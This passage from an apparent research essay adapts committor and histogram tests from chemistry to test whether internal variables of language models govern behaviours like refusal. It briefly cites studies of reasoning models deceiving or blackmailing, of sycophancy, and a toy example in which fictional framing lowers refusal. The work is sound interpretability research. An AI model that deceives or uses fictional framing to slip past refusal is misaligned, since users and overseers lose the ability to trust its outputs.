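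Retinal crosses in 0.13 picoseconds on average, which Töpfer and colleagues found too short for the energy of the twist to spread through the rest of the molecule. They attribute the S-shaped path to this short time and to a difference in mass, since the angle θ₁ involves four heavy atoms while θ₂ involves a hydrogen atom, which can move faster. The path of lowest free energy is a straight line, so it does not predict the S shape. Töpfer and colleagues say their method is limited because it uses only positions, and they propose a committor that also depends on velocities. A coordinate made only of positions could pass the histogram test perfectly and still miss information about which trajectories will finish the crossing.

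### Testing averages in the laboratory

The histogram test is impossible in a laboratory, because nobody can return a real molecule to exactly the same configuration and release it again. Chodera and Pande (2011), in *Splitting probabilities as a test of reaction coordinate choice in single-molecule experiments*, proposed a test that needs only a long recording of one measured coordinate, x. Each time the molecule passes through a given x, the experimenter notes whether it next reaches a lower boundary a or an upper boundary b. The fraction of visits that reach a first is the observed average committor towards a. The prediction comes from the earlier formula for a particle on a line, extended to let the speed of diffusion vary along x:

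p_a(x) = ∫ from x to b of e^{F(u)/kT}/D(u) du ÷ ∫ from a to b of e^{F(u)/kT}/D(u) du,

where F is the free energy along x and D is the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the molecule moves at each point. If observation and prediction disagree, x is a poor reaction coordinate or the model of its motion is wrong.

The first trial of the test used a simulated particle in two dimensions. The free energy along either axis had two clear wells with a barrier between them, but both axes failed the test. A diagonal coordinate that earlier work had shown to be good passed. The second trial used a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, which an optical trap held under constant tension while it opened and closed. With a constant D, the molecule's length clearly failed between 535 and 545 nanometres. Allowing D to vary with length removed much of the disagreement, but a statistically significant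 part remained.

Chodera and Pande call their test necessary but not sufficient, because it compares only averages and cannot detect a wide spread in the committors being averaged. But it covers the whole range of x, while a histogram usually covers one value.

### Forced and spontaneous transitions

The hairpin was under tension throughout, and Chodera and Pande note that they could not tell whether a good coordinate under force would also be good without it. The problem is greater when researchers force the transition itself. In a typical pulling simulation, they add the energy of an artificial spring,

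½κ(q − q₀(t))²,

and move its anchor q₀ from the value of q in A to its value in B. With a stiff enough spring, q has to follow. If the rest of the molecule goes along, the transition completes, and q controls the outcome in the sense that changing q changed it. But q may not govern the unforced transition. The committor describes trajectories that nobody is pushing, and the pulling run contains none. The spring can push the molecule over a barrier that it would almost never cross by itself, while the variable that normally decides the outcome is merely dragged along.

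The route a molecule takes as it unfolds can depend on where the force acts. In *Single-molecule chemo-mechanical unfolding reveals multiple transition state barriers*, researchers pulled a small protein in two geometries. An unzipping pull left it on the pathway it favours without force, while a shearing pull moved most of the unfolding to other pathways at every force studied. The protein unfolded in both cases, so the researchers could not have identified its natural route just by seeing it unfold. The route can also depend on pulling speed. In the simulations in *Complexity of Guanine Quadruplex Unfolding Pathways Revealed by Atomistic Pulling Simulations*, a four-stranded DNA structure unfolded in bigger jumps under fast pulling and passed through more intermediate states under slow pulling.

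Researchers can test whether a forced route is natural by removing the force. Li and Ma (2024), in *Enhanced Sampling of Protein Conformational Changes via True Reaction Coordinates*, simulated HIV protease, an enzyme with two flaps that close over a bound drug. The drug normally stays in place for about ten days. They applied force along coordinates that they had identified from the way energy spreads through the protein, which opened the flaps and released the drug within 200 picoseconds. They then started unforced trajectories, with random momenta, from configurations along the forced ones. Some of these connected the closed and open states, which is good evidence that the forced route was close to a natural one. Force along a commonly used coordinate instead drove the process along a route that they judged unphysical.

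## Can the probability of an outcome be measured partway through a model's answer?

A simulator can return a molecule to a chosen configuration and release it many times. Similarly, a program can stop a language model's answer at some point, keep the text so far, and have the model finish it repeatedly with new random draws. This is called resampling, and the fixed text, including the prompt, is called the prefix.

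If k of M continuations from a prefix s show the behaviour, the estimated outcome probability is

p̂(s) = k / M,

with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/M),

where p is the true probability. At p = 0.5 the standard error is 0.071 with 50 continuations, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.1. It is 0.050 with 100 continuations and 0.224 with five. The error shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, but a rare outcome may then not appear at all. If its probability is 0.02, there is a 36% chance that 50 continuations contain no example of it.

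At given sampling settings, a prefix includes everything that affects the probability of the outcome, provided it contains any reasoning the user doesn't see. A molecule's configuration is less complete because it omits the momenta, which also affect the outcome.

The outcome probability also equals the average of its values after each possible next token w:

p(s) = Σ P(w | s) p(s + w).

A new token can raise or lower the probability, but the expected change is zero, which makes the probability a martingale. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) applies this rule to the probability that a reasoning model's final answer will be correct. The rule is a useful check on resampling experiments, because a consistent rise or fall in the average must come from a change in how the model continues the text or from the choice of prefixes.

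### Sudden changes within an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, estimated outcome probabilities token by token in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and started with one answer to each question. At every position in that answer, they took up to ten possible next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then weighted these by the token probabilities to get a distribution over final answers at each position.

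In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token. There the model named Mia Sara instead, and nearly all the probability shifted to that wrong answer. Other turning points looked trivial. In a mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add an inessential detail.

A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, and in 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It found them in around 30% of answers on three other tasks, 7% for stories and none for a simple coin-flip puzzle. These percentages are rough because each task had only 30 questions. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its own probability. Sampling already favours probable continuations, so this weighting counts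 probability twice and may make the distributions look more decisive than a plain count would.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports similar jumps in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. On mathematics problems, many of its reasoning traces went straight from no confident guess to a confident guess at the final answer. Later steps seemed to have no influence on that answer.

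Even a strong preference can change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked the probabilities that an agent assigned to moving up, down, left or right as it reasoned. When the action it eventually took already had a probability above 0.9, there was still a 0.089 chance that its preferred action would change at least once more. Measurements like these can show which two tested prefixes a change falls between, but not exactly where it happens.

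### The effect of one sentence

Resampling before and after a sentence shows how much that sentence changes the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model had to write a new sentence there. They measured the difference between the two distributions of final answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

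Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)],

where P(a) is the probability of answer a without the original sentence and Q(a) is the probability with it. The divergence is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

The new sentence often paraphrases the original, which hides the original's effect. Suppose the answer is correct 90% of the time after the original sentence and 10% of the time after one with a different meaning. If 90 of 100 new sentences paraphrase the original, accuracy across all 100 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the original looks unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared meanings with a separate network that turns sentences into vectors, and kept only continuations whose new sentence differed enough from the original. In this example the filter would reveal the drop from 0.9 to 0.1, but it would leave only ten continuations, so the estimate of 0.1 would have a standard error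 of 0.095. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes noisy when fewer than about ten remain.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, while calculations had smaller ones. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on track to answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, was falling. The 13th sentence, which began a conversion to decimal, raised that chance sharply.

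### Why an early answer is not enough

A method that takes less compute is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) does this every 30 tokens with five short samples, so its estimates come in steps of 0.2. If there are only a few possible answers, sampling is unnecessary. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each answer by multiplying the token probabilities within each wording of the answer, then adding the results for all the wordings.

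Both methods measure the answer available at that point in the text, which can differ greatly from the answer the model would reach by continuing. In the binary-digits problem, forced answers did not show the importance of the 13th sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Forced answers also generally made calculations look like the most important sentences, even though an earlier plan may have made those calculations almost inevitable.

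Zhou and colleagues separated the two quantities with a misleading hint. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time if it had to answer immediately. But the hint barely changed the outcome probability: if the model could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the hint.

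### Do late forks damage accuracy?

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how quickly a model's options narrow as it writes. Its branching factor, e raised to the average entropy per token, is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. This number can start at about 12 for a model without assistant training and 1.2 for one with it, and it usually falls as the answer gets longer.

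They then resampled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers to MMLU questions, starting from the 25th or the 200th token. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it fell more when resampling started at the 200th token. They conclude that the model was already committed to a path, so departing from it late was error-prone.

The martingale rule makes this explanation doubtful. If the prefixes are a fair sample of the model's own writing and the settings stay the same, average accuracy after resampling must match the original accuracy, wherever the fork is. Commitment can make some prefixes much better than others, but it cannot lower their average accuracy. Something else must have differed between the original and resampled runs, such as the sampling settings, the length limit or the selection of answers. Selecting only answers that were originally correct would lower accuracy after resampling, but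 by less at the later fork. The result is weak evidence that forking late does damage by itself.

A model's current answer usually predicts its final one, but how reliably it does so varies between prefixes. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would have answered correctly if stopped, and generated four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, which is consistent with the martingale rule because the comparison is between an immediate answer and a final one. At 348 of the points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. But at the 12 points where the original run had gone on to end wrongly, only 47.9% of new continuations did, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

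### Transition path sampling for text

If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, ordinary sampling will rarely find it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted transition path sampling to this problem. They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and had it write 100 tokens after an opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. One of their questions was how often it would produce text that is hard to read. They scored readability as

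φ = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43,

so long words and long sentences give a high score. The sampling works as follows:

1. Start with a completion and choose a random point at which to cut it.
2. Keep the text before the cut and let the model regrow the rest.
3. Compute φ for the old and new completions.
4. Accept the new one with probability min{1, exp[−λ(φ_new − φ_old)]}. Otherwise keep the old one.
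5. Repeat many times.

The number λ sets the bias. At λ = 0 the sampler accepts every change, while a negative λ favours higher scores. In the long run, completion x appears with probability

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^{−λφ(x)} / Z(λ),

where p(x) is its probability under the model and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The acceptance rule doesn't need p(x), because the model itself regrows the text and so already proposes completions in the right proportions.

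To recover the true probabilities, Dorman and colleagues undo the bias. If it made a completion a thousand times more common, that completion should count for a thousandth as much. They combined samples from several biases λ_j, giving each completion the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_j [α_j e^{−λ_jφ(x)} / Z(λ_j)],

where α_j is the share of the samples that came from bias λ_j. The values of Z are unknown, but each one is itself an average over the weighted samples, so a program can solve for all of them together. Chemists use the same method, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, to calculate free energies.

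For comparison, Dorman and colleagues sampled about four million completions directly, using a similar number of tokens. The biased method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, both for readability and for a second score, the log-probability of the completion. In the extreme tails, some estimates changed by about 100% when the number of steps doubled, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Many of the least readable completions repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned them surprisingly high probabilities.

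The method estimates how often a whole completion has some unusual property. Dorman and colleagues did not read the model's activations or compare the outcome probabilities of prefixes with the same value of an internal variable. Their results therefore cannot show that any variable controls an outcome, though the method could help collect prefixes that lead to rare behaviour.

It also works poorly for yes-or-no outcomes. A nearly unsafe completion gets the same score as a clearly safe one, so the bias cannot move the text gradually towards the target. Dorman and colleagues suggest a smoother substitute, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. The openings of completions also change slowly, because cutting near the start discards almost everything that made a completion unusual, and the sampler usually rejects the replacement.

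### Cost, judges and sampling settings

Resampling a modest number of prefixes is practical. With 100 prefixes, 20 continuations from each and 1,000 tokens per continuation, it takes two million tokens. Measuring every position takes far more. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens, or $2 at GPT-3.5's price, for a single short answer. Rare outcomes also require many samples, since measuring a probability p to within 10% of its value takes about 100(1 − p)/p continuations per prefix. That is 100 at p = 0.5 but roughly 100,000 at p = 0.001.

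Some continuations run out of tokens before they reach an answer, just as a trajectory may reach neither A nor B. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 44% of the reasoning traces, and one of 16,384 cut off 11%. Experimenters have to decide how to count unfinished continuations, and their choice can change the estimated probability considerably.

A program can check a mathematical answer, but deception and blackmail, which researchers have also studied by resampling, usually require a judge, often another language model. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction a of harmless continuations and misses a fraction b of harmful ones, the measured rate is

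p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With a = 0.02 and b = 0, a true probability of 0.01 is measured as about 0.03, and sampling more continuations will not correct the error. Errors that depend on the style of the text are worse for a histogram test. They can make two prefixes with the same outcome probability look different, so a variable that governs the behaviour could appear to fail the test.

The outcome probability also depends on how the program draws tokens. The program divides the token scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities, so a lower T favours the most likely tokens. A top-p setting discards the least likely ones. When Yang and colleagues switched from T = 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 to T = 1 and no truncation on science questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 37%, but the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

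Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, make this dependence explicit for masked diffusion language models, which start with every token hidden and reveal them over many steps. They borrow the word "committor" for the probability that a partial output will end up satisfying a constraint in the prompt. A technique that strengthens the prompt's influence can be left on or switched off for the remaining steps, and each partial output has a committor for each case. The difference between the two committors measures how much the technique can still help.

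Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prefix has exactly one continuation and every outcome probability is 0 or 1. A histogram of these probabilities can have peaks only at 0 and 1, and it cannot distinguish finely balanced prefixes from those whose outcome is nearly certain. A useful test therefore has to sample at a stated temperature, preferably the one at which people use the model.

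## What would a histogram test of a model variable look like?

Researchers outside chemistry already use the committor. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) mentions its use in genetics, where it is the probability that a gene variant takes over a population before disappearing, and in forecasting El Niño and sudden warming in the stratosphere. For language models, Dorman and colleagues adapted the chemists' method of sampling rare transitions, and several groups have estimated outcome probabilities by resampling. But as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a histogram test of a variable inside a language model, so the tests described below are a proposal.

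The closest published experiment is by Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They resampled a model's answers from many points and trained linear probes to predict the resulting distribution of final answers from the activation at each point. They did not collect prefixes with the same value of a variable and compare their outcome probabilities.

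A histogram test needs many prefixes and a candidate variable, such as the projection v·h at a chosen layer and token position. A researcher can compare prefixes that already share a value of the variable, set the variable to the same value for every prefix, or keep the variable's value and replace the rest of the activation.

### Matching prefixes

The matching test is the closest to the chemists' procedure, because it leaves the model's activations alone:

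1. Choose the direction, layer and token position, the behaviour, the rule for judging it and the sampling temperature.
2. Collect a large pool of prefixes from a stated source and compute v·h for each. This takes one pass through the model per prefix, with no sampling.
3. Pick a value q* and keep the prefixes whose projection lies in a narrow band around it.
4. Sample N continuations from each of these prefixes and estimate its outcome probability.
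5. Plot the estimates, subtract the sampling noise from their variance as chemists do, and repeat at other values of q*.

If the variable governs the behaviour, the histogram for each of its values has one narrow peak. The test is most informative at values where the average outcome probability is near one half. When the average is close to 0 or 1, the probability can't vary much between prefixes, so even a poor variable gives a narrow peak.

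### Overwriting activations

The setting test forces every prefix to have the same value. If v has unit length, the change is

h → h + (q* − v·h)v,

which makes the projection exactly q* and leaves the perpendicular components alone. Ablation is the special case q* = 0. The researcher then samples continuations from each altered state. If the variable governs the behaviour, prefixes that started with very different outcome probabilities should converge on a single probability, and it should be the one that the matching test found at q*.

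The exchange test keeps the variable and replaces everything else. With activations h₁ and h₂ from two prefixes, it changes the first to

h₁ → (v·h₁)v + [h₂ − (v·h₂)v].

The new activation has the first prefix's value of the variable and the second prefix's value of everything perpendicular to it. If the variable governs the behaviour, the outcome probability should stay where it was for the first prefix. (Causal scrubbing, an existing method, also replaces activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant.)

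The exchange test needs a control, because if the model barely uses an activation, replacing it could have no effect, and every variable would pass. The control replaces all of h₁ with h₂, using two prefixes with clearly different outcome probabilities. If the outcome probability moves to the second prefix's value after the full replacement but does not change when the variable is kept, the variable carries what matters at that position.

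Even then, the test covers only one position. Later tokens can still attend to the activations at earlier tokens, which neither overwriting test changes. A researcher could swap activations at every position, but only between two prefixes of the same length whose tokens correspond in some sensible way.

### A variable that steers but does not govern

A small invented example shows how a variable can pass a steering experiment and fail a histogram test. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability

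p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r + 3z)}).

This is the logistic function of r + 3z, so r + 3z is the log-odds of refusal, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A researcher has found r but hasn't noticed z, which could represent whether the request is framed as fiction (z = −1) or not (z = +1). The two values of z are equally common at every value of r.

| r | Refusal, z = −1 | Refusal, z = +1 | Average refusal | True spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
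| −4 | 0.1% | 26.9% | 13.5% | 0.134 |
| 0 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 50.0% | 0.453 |
| +4 | 73.1% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 0.134 |

A typical steering experiment measures an average. Raising r from −4 to +4 increases the average refusal rate from 13.5% to 86.5%, so steering works and r controls refusal.

In the matching test at r = 0, by contrast, half of the prefixes have a refusal probability of 4.7% and the other half 95.3%, for an average of exactly one half. With 20 continuations per prefix, the standard deviation of the observed refusal rates would be 0.455, compared with 0.112 for a variable that governs refusal. The histogram has two peaks, so r fails the test.

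It also fails both overwriting tests. Setting r to 0 in every prefix leaves the refusal rate at 4.7% for fictional requests and 95.3% for the others. In an exchange at r = 0, replacing the rest of a plain request's activation with the rest of a fictional request's lowers the refusal rate from 95.3% to 4.7%.

The result also depends on the value chosen for r. Setting r to 10 would push the refusal probability above 99.9% for every prefix, so the probabilities would converge even though z still adds or subtracts 3 in the log-odds. At r = 4 the spread is only 0.134, which is below the 0.15 that Peters suggested as a minimum standard for committors centred on one half. But the difference can still matter in practice, because a developer who steered r to +4 would see 86.5% refusal overall while the model still complied with 26.9% of the fictional requests.

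Real models sometimes combine influences in a similar way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They steered the model along a direction for the same persona and measured the probability that its next yes-or-no answer would fit. They modelled the log-odds of a fitting answer as

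a·m + b + γN^{1−α},

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants that they fitted to the data. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five personas. Steering strength clearly controls the answer, but at any fixed strength the answer also depends on the number of examples, which plays a role like that of z.

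A correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that m and N together determine the answer either. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions, and note that it fits the averages better than the raw data. Individual questions with the same steering strength and number of examples could still have quite different probabilities, and a histogram of those probabilities would show how much they vary.

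If steering adds a constant to the log-odds, it will also seem to work better when the outcome is uncertain. Adding 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% to only 7%. Zur and colleagues found this pattern in a multiple-choice problem where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrongly answered "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer, "3% profit", worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and almost never worked after that. Across token positions, steering success and the unsteered probability of the correct answer had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. Zur and colleagues suggest that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The logistic curve alone would produce some of this correlation, even if steering changed the log-odds by the same amount at every position.

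Steering can also make different internal variables look alike. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along any of several refusal-related directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Sparse autoencoders revealed differences that the trade-off didn't show, with a few features shared across refusals and many others specific to a style or subject.

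### A copy that nothing reads

Suppose the model also computes c = r + 3z and writes it along a direction that no later part of the network reads. A prefix with r = 3 and z = −1 has c = 0, and so does one with r = −3 and z = +1. Both have a refusal probability of 50%. Any two prefixes with the same c have the same refusal probability, so the matching test gives a single narrow peak at every value of c.

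Yet steering c from −7 to +7 leaves every refusal probability unchanged, because the model's output depends on r and z, not on the copy. Like the barometer's needle, c is an excellent predictor with no effect. Because p(s) = f(c(s)) holds on every state that ordinary text produces, only altering c reveals that it is inert.

The copy also fails the overwriting tests. Setting c to 0 everywhere leaves the refusal probabilities as far apart as before. When a researcher swaps in a new activation but keeps c the same, refusal follows the new activation's r and z. The table compares r and the copy with a third case, in which the sum r + 3z is the only thing the later layers read that affects refusal.

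| Variable | Steering | Matching | Setting | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r alone | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unread copy of r + 3z | No effect | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| r + 3z, as read by later layers | Works | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A claim that a variable governs behaviour causally needs both steering, to check that the variable has an effect, and matching, to check that it does not leave out another cause, because each test misses the error that the other detects. Both faulty variables in this example also fail the overwriting tests, but those tests use altered activations, which may not behave like ordinary ones. Matching is the only one of the four tests that never alters the model.

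A stricter check is whether the matching results predict the steering results. If prefixes with c = 0 refuse 50% of the time and prefixes with c = 2 refuse 88% of the time, then raising c from 0 to 2 in any one prefix should raise its refusal probability from 50% to 88%. The prediction has to hold for individual prefixes. In the example, r would pass if we compared only averages, because prefixes that naturally have r = 0 and prefixes with r set to 0 both refuse half the time.

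A variable can predict a model's outcomes well even when it cannot affect them. Zur and colleagues compared two probes that predicted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answer distributions on ten mathematics problems. One used Llama's own activations, and the other used the activations of a separate model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, on the same text. At layer 8, the error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer with certainty gave an error of 0.85. Gemma's activations therefore gave about nine-tenths of the improvement over this baseline that Llama's did, though nothing inside Gemma can influence what Llama writes.

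Zur and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that Llama's activations may carry information about its future answers beyond what is in the text, but the gap is weak evidence for this. Gemma is the smaller model, so its activations may be a poorer summary of the text. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out token positions rather than new problems. Outcome probabilities often stay the same for long stretches, so a probe could do well at a held-out position because it was trained on neighbouring ones.

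### A graded score

Real variables will rarely pass or fail a histogram test outright, so a graded score would be useful. One option is the share of the variation in outcome probability that disappears when the variable is fixed:

S = 1 − E[Var(p | r)] / Var(p).

The numerator is the variance of p among prefixes with the same r, averaged over all values of r. The denominator is the variance of p over all prefixes. A variable that governs the behaviour scores 1, while one that scores 0 has the same average outcome probability at every value. Sampling noise inflates both variances, so both need the chemists' correction.

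Suppose r takes the values −4, 0 and 4 equally often. When r is fixed at each of these values, the remaining variance in the outcome probability is 0.018, 0.205 and 0.018, which averages 0.080. The total variance is 0.169, so r scores 1 − 0.080/0.169 = 0.53. The same calculation gives the overlooked variable z a score of 0.34. The unread copy scores 1, because the score measures only how well a variable predicts the outcome probability. The score should therefore be reported with a steering result.

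In chemistry, Mori and colleagues similarly judge a trial coordinate by how far the committors of individual configurations fall from a smooth S-shaped curve. The variance score doesn't require choosing the curve in advance.

The score also needs a baseline, because dividing a small number of prefixes into narrow bands makes any variable look informative. If a researcher sorts 100 prefixes into 20 bands of five and calculates S directly from the variances within and between bands, an irrelevant variable scores 0.19 on average. Testing random directions on the same prefixes with the same bands shows how much of a score comes from this effect, and how widely the relevant information is spread through the activations. A score of 0.5 means little if random directions typically reach 0.4. The fairest comparison uses random directions along which the activations vary, since the projection on some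 directions hardly changes from one text to another.

A researcher can use a low score to look for the missing variable. To account for the water around methyl chloride, Leitold and colleagues added a variable that measured how far the charges on the reacting atoms departed from their average values at a given stage of the reaction. This variable predicted the outcome very poorly by itself and was useful only in combination with the standard coordinate.

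The same idea would work for a model. A researcher could take the prefixes with r near 0, separate those that usually lead to refusal from those that usually lead to compliance, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. In the example, the difference would point along z. The researcher would need to test the new pair of variables on fresh prefixes, because activations have thousands of dimensions and some direction will separate almost any two groups drawn from only 100 prefixes. A steering test would also be needed, since the new direction might be a copy of z that the rest of the model doesn't use.

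### How a language model differs from a molecule

At equilibrium, temperature and energy determine how often a molecule visits each configuration, so two chemists who study the same system should agree on what to sample. Prompts have no such natural distribution, so researchers have to choose them. If the pool contained no fictional requests, z would always be +1 and r would pass every test. The choice also affects the score, even for the same model. In the example, r scores 0.53 when its values are −4, 0 and 4, but 0.88 when they are only −4 and 4, and almost exactly 1 when they are −10 and 10. A pool of obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests could therefore make a variable appear to govern refusal when it fails badly on anything in between. The prompts need to come from the setting the result is about, such as ordinary use or deliberate attacks.

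A simulator can also hold a coordinate still while the rest of the molecule keeps moving. In a language model nothing else moves, because the prefix determines every activation, apart from small rounding differences. To find another natural state with the same value of r, a researcher has to find another text, and its value will never be exactly the same. This is manageable if the band is narrow. In the example, if r is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, this variation adds a spread of at most about 0.03 to the refusal probabilities. Because the prefix determines the activations, Llama's activations also cannot contain information that is absent from the text and the model's weights. They can only make existing information easier for a probe to extract.

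Overwriting creates a different problem, because the rest of the activation stays as it was and the combination may be one that no text would produce. When a chemist holds a molecule at some value of a coordinate, the other atoms readjust to it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the S-shaped response to steering held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. A setting test should therefore use values that the variable takes naturally, and an exchange test should use pairs of prefixes whose values are already close. If an overwriting test fails but the matching test passes, the cause may be an unnatural activation or an unread copy.

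The model also computes the variable anew at every token, so if an experimenter sets r once, at the end of the prefix, the model can recompute it from the earlier text at the next token. The experimenter could instead hold r fixed throughout the continuation, but that would give the outcome probability of an altered model rather than the original. The chemists' test removes the artificial force on the molecule before launching trajectories, so the closer equivalent is to set r once and let the model continue unaided.

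The effect of a brief change can wear off, however. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) steered a reasoning model away from deception for 50 tokens, starting from points where it was likely to deceive. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They describe this reduction as a lower bound on what stronger steering could do, because the model could commit to deception again once the steering stopped. A small effect from a single change is therefore weak evidence that a variable is unimportant.

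Once a molecule in a chemical reaction reaches B, it usually stays there for a long time, so its first arrival can be counted as the outcome. Outcomes in a language model can be less stable. A model can begin to refuse and then comply, or start to answer and then stop. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agents changed their preferred action an average of 6.0 times before settling on one. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) has separate categories for reasoning in which the correct answer stops being the most likely one and later regains that place, and for reasoning in which it never does. A histogram test should therefore judge the complete response, using a rule fixed in advance that also covers partial compliance. Stopping at the first sentence that sounds like a refusal would count a response as a refusal even if the model later complied.

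The most practical difficulty is that few ordinary prompts have intermediate refusal rates. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A larger model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 68% of the requests, all 20 replies had the same label. For only 7.9%, the most common label covered just 40 to 60% of the replies, and most of these requests involved copyright. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies for 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

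A histogram test on requests like these would have few intermediate cases and would mostly test how the model handles copyright. We also can't get the outcome probabilities directly from Larsen's data, because the 20 replies mix four temperatures, and five replies at a single temperature are too few to estimate a probability with much precision.

Researchers could write borderline requests, or use prefixes from partway through an answer, where the outcome may still be open. Merrill and Srivastava's method could help with the second approach. They sampled 50 continuations from each of about 1.46 million prefixes in four reasoning models, and used a binary search to find where the probability of deception first rises above one half. The search needs far fewer samples than measuring that probability at every sentence.

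But researchers must not choose prefixes for the histogram by their outcome probabilities. Keeping only prefixes with a probability near one half would give the histogram a narrow peak for any variable, even a random direction. Such prefixes are suitable for the reversed test that Geissler and colleagues ran on ion pairs, which fixes the outcome probability and lets the variable vary. For the histogram test, a researcher could use the search to find suitable kinds of task, generate new answers to similar tasks, and then select prefixes only by the value of the variable.

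## What do steering, ablation and patching establish?

Nearly all the published evidence about control variables comes from steering, ablation and patching. A successful intervention shows that changing the activation had an effect, but finding out why takes control experiments. None of the three operations can show on its own whether other variables matter too.

### Steering and its controls

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a certain vector at a certain layer and strength changes the model's behaviour on prompts like those tested. With good controls, it also shows that the effect is specific to that direction and would not result from just any disturbance of similar size. It does not show that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

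The most common control is a random direction of equal length, but a random direction can also affect the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction reduced the share of a model's outputs in a "social" category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At a lower strength, steering towards the category produced a larger share of social outputs than the random direction did, but not clearly larger than no steering. This can happen if the random direction reduces the share. An experimenter needs to compare steering with both no steering and a random direction, and preferably with many random directions.

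Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. For a small push of strength c along v, the average change in the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about

½c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore chose a strength for each direction that disturbed Qwen3-14B's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. A direction against sycophancy then had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions.

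Luo and colleagues also tried a harder control. The sycophancy direction was an average of differences between paired activations, so they flipped the sign of each difference at random and averaged again. Four of 320 such directions had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed the strict significance test they had set in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the original. If most of the differences lie along one line, any signed average of them will tend to lie along it too, so this control partly compares the direction with near copies of itself, and failing it is weak evidence against the direction.

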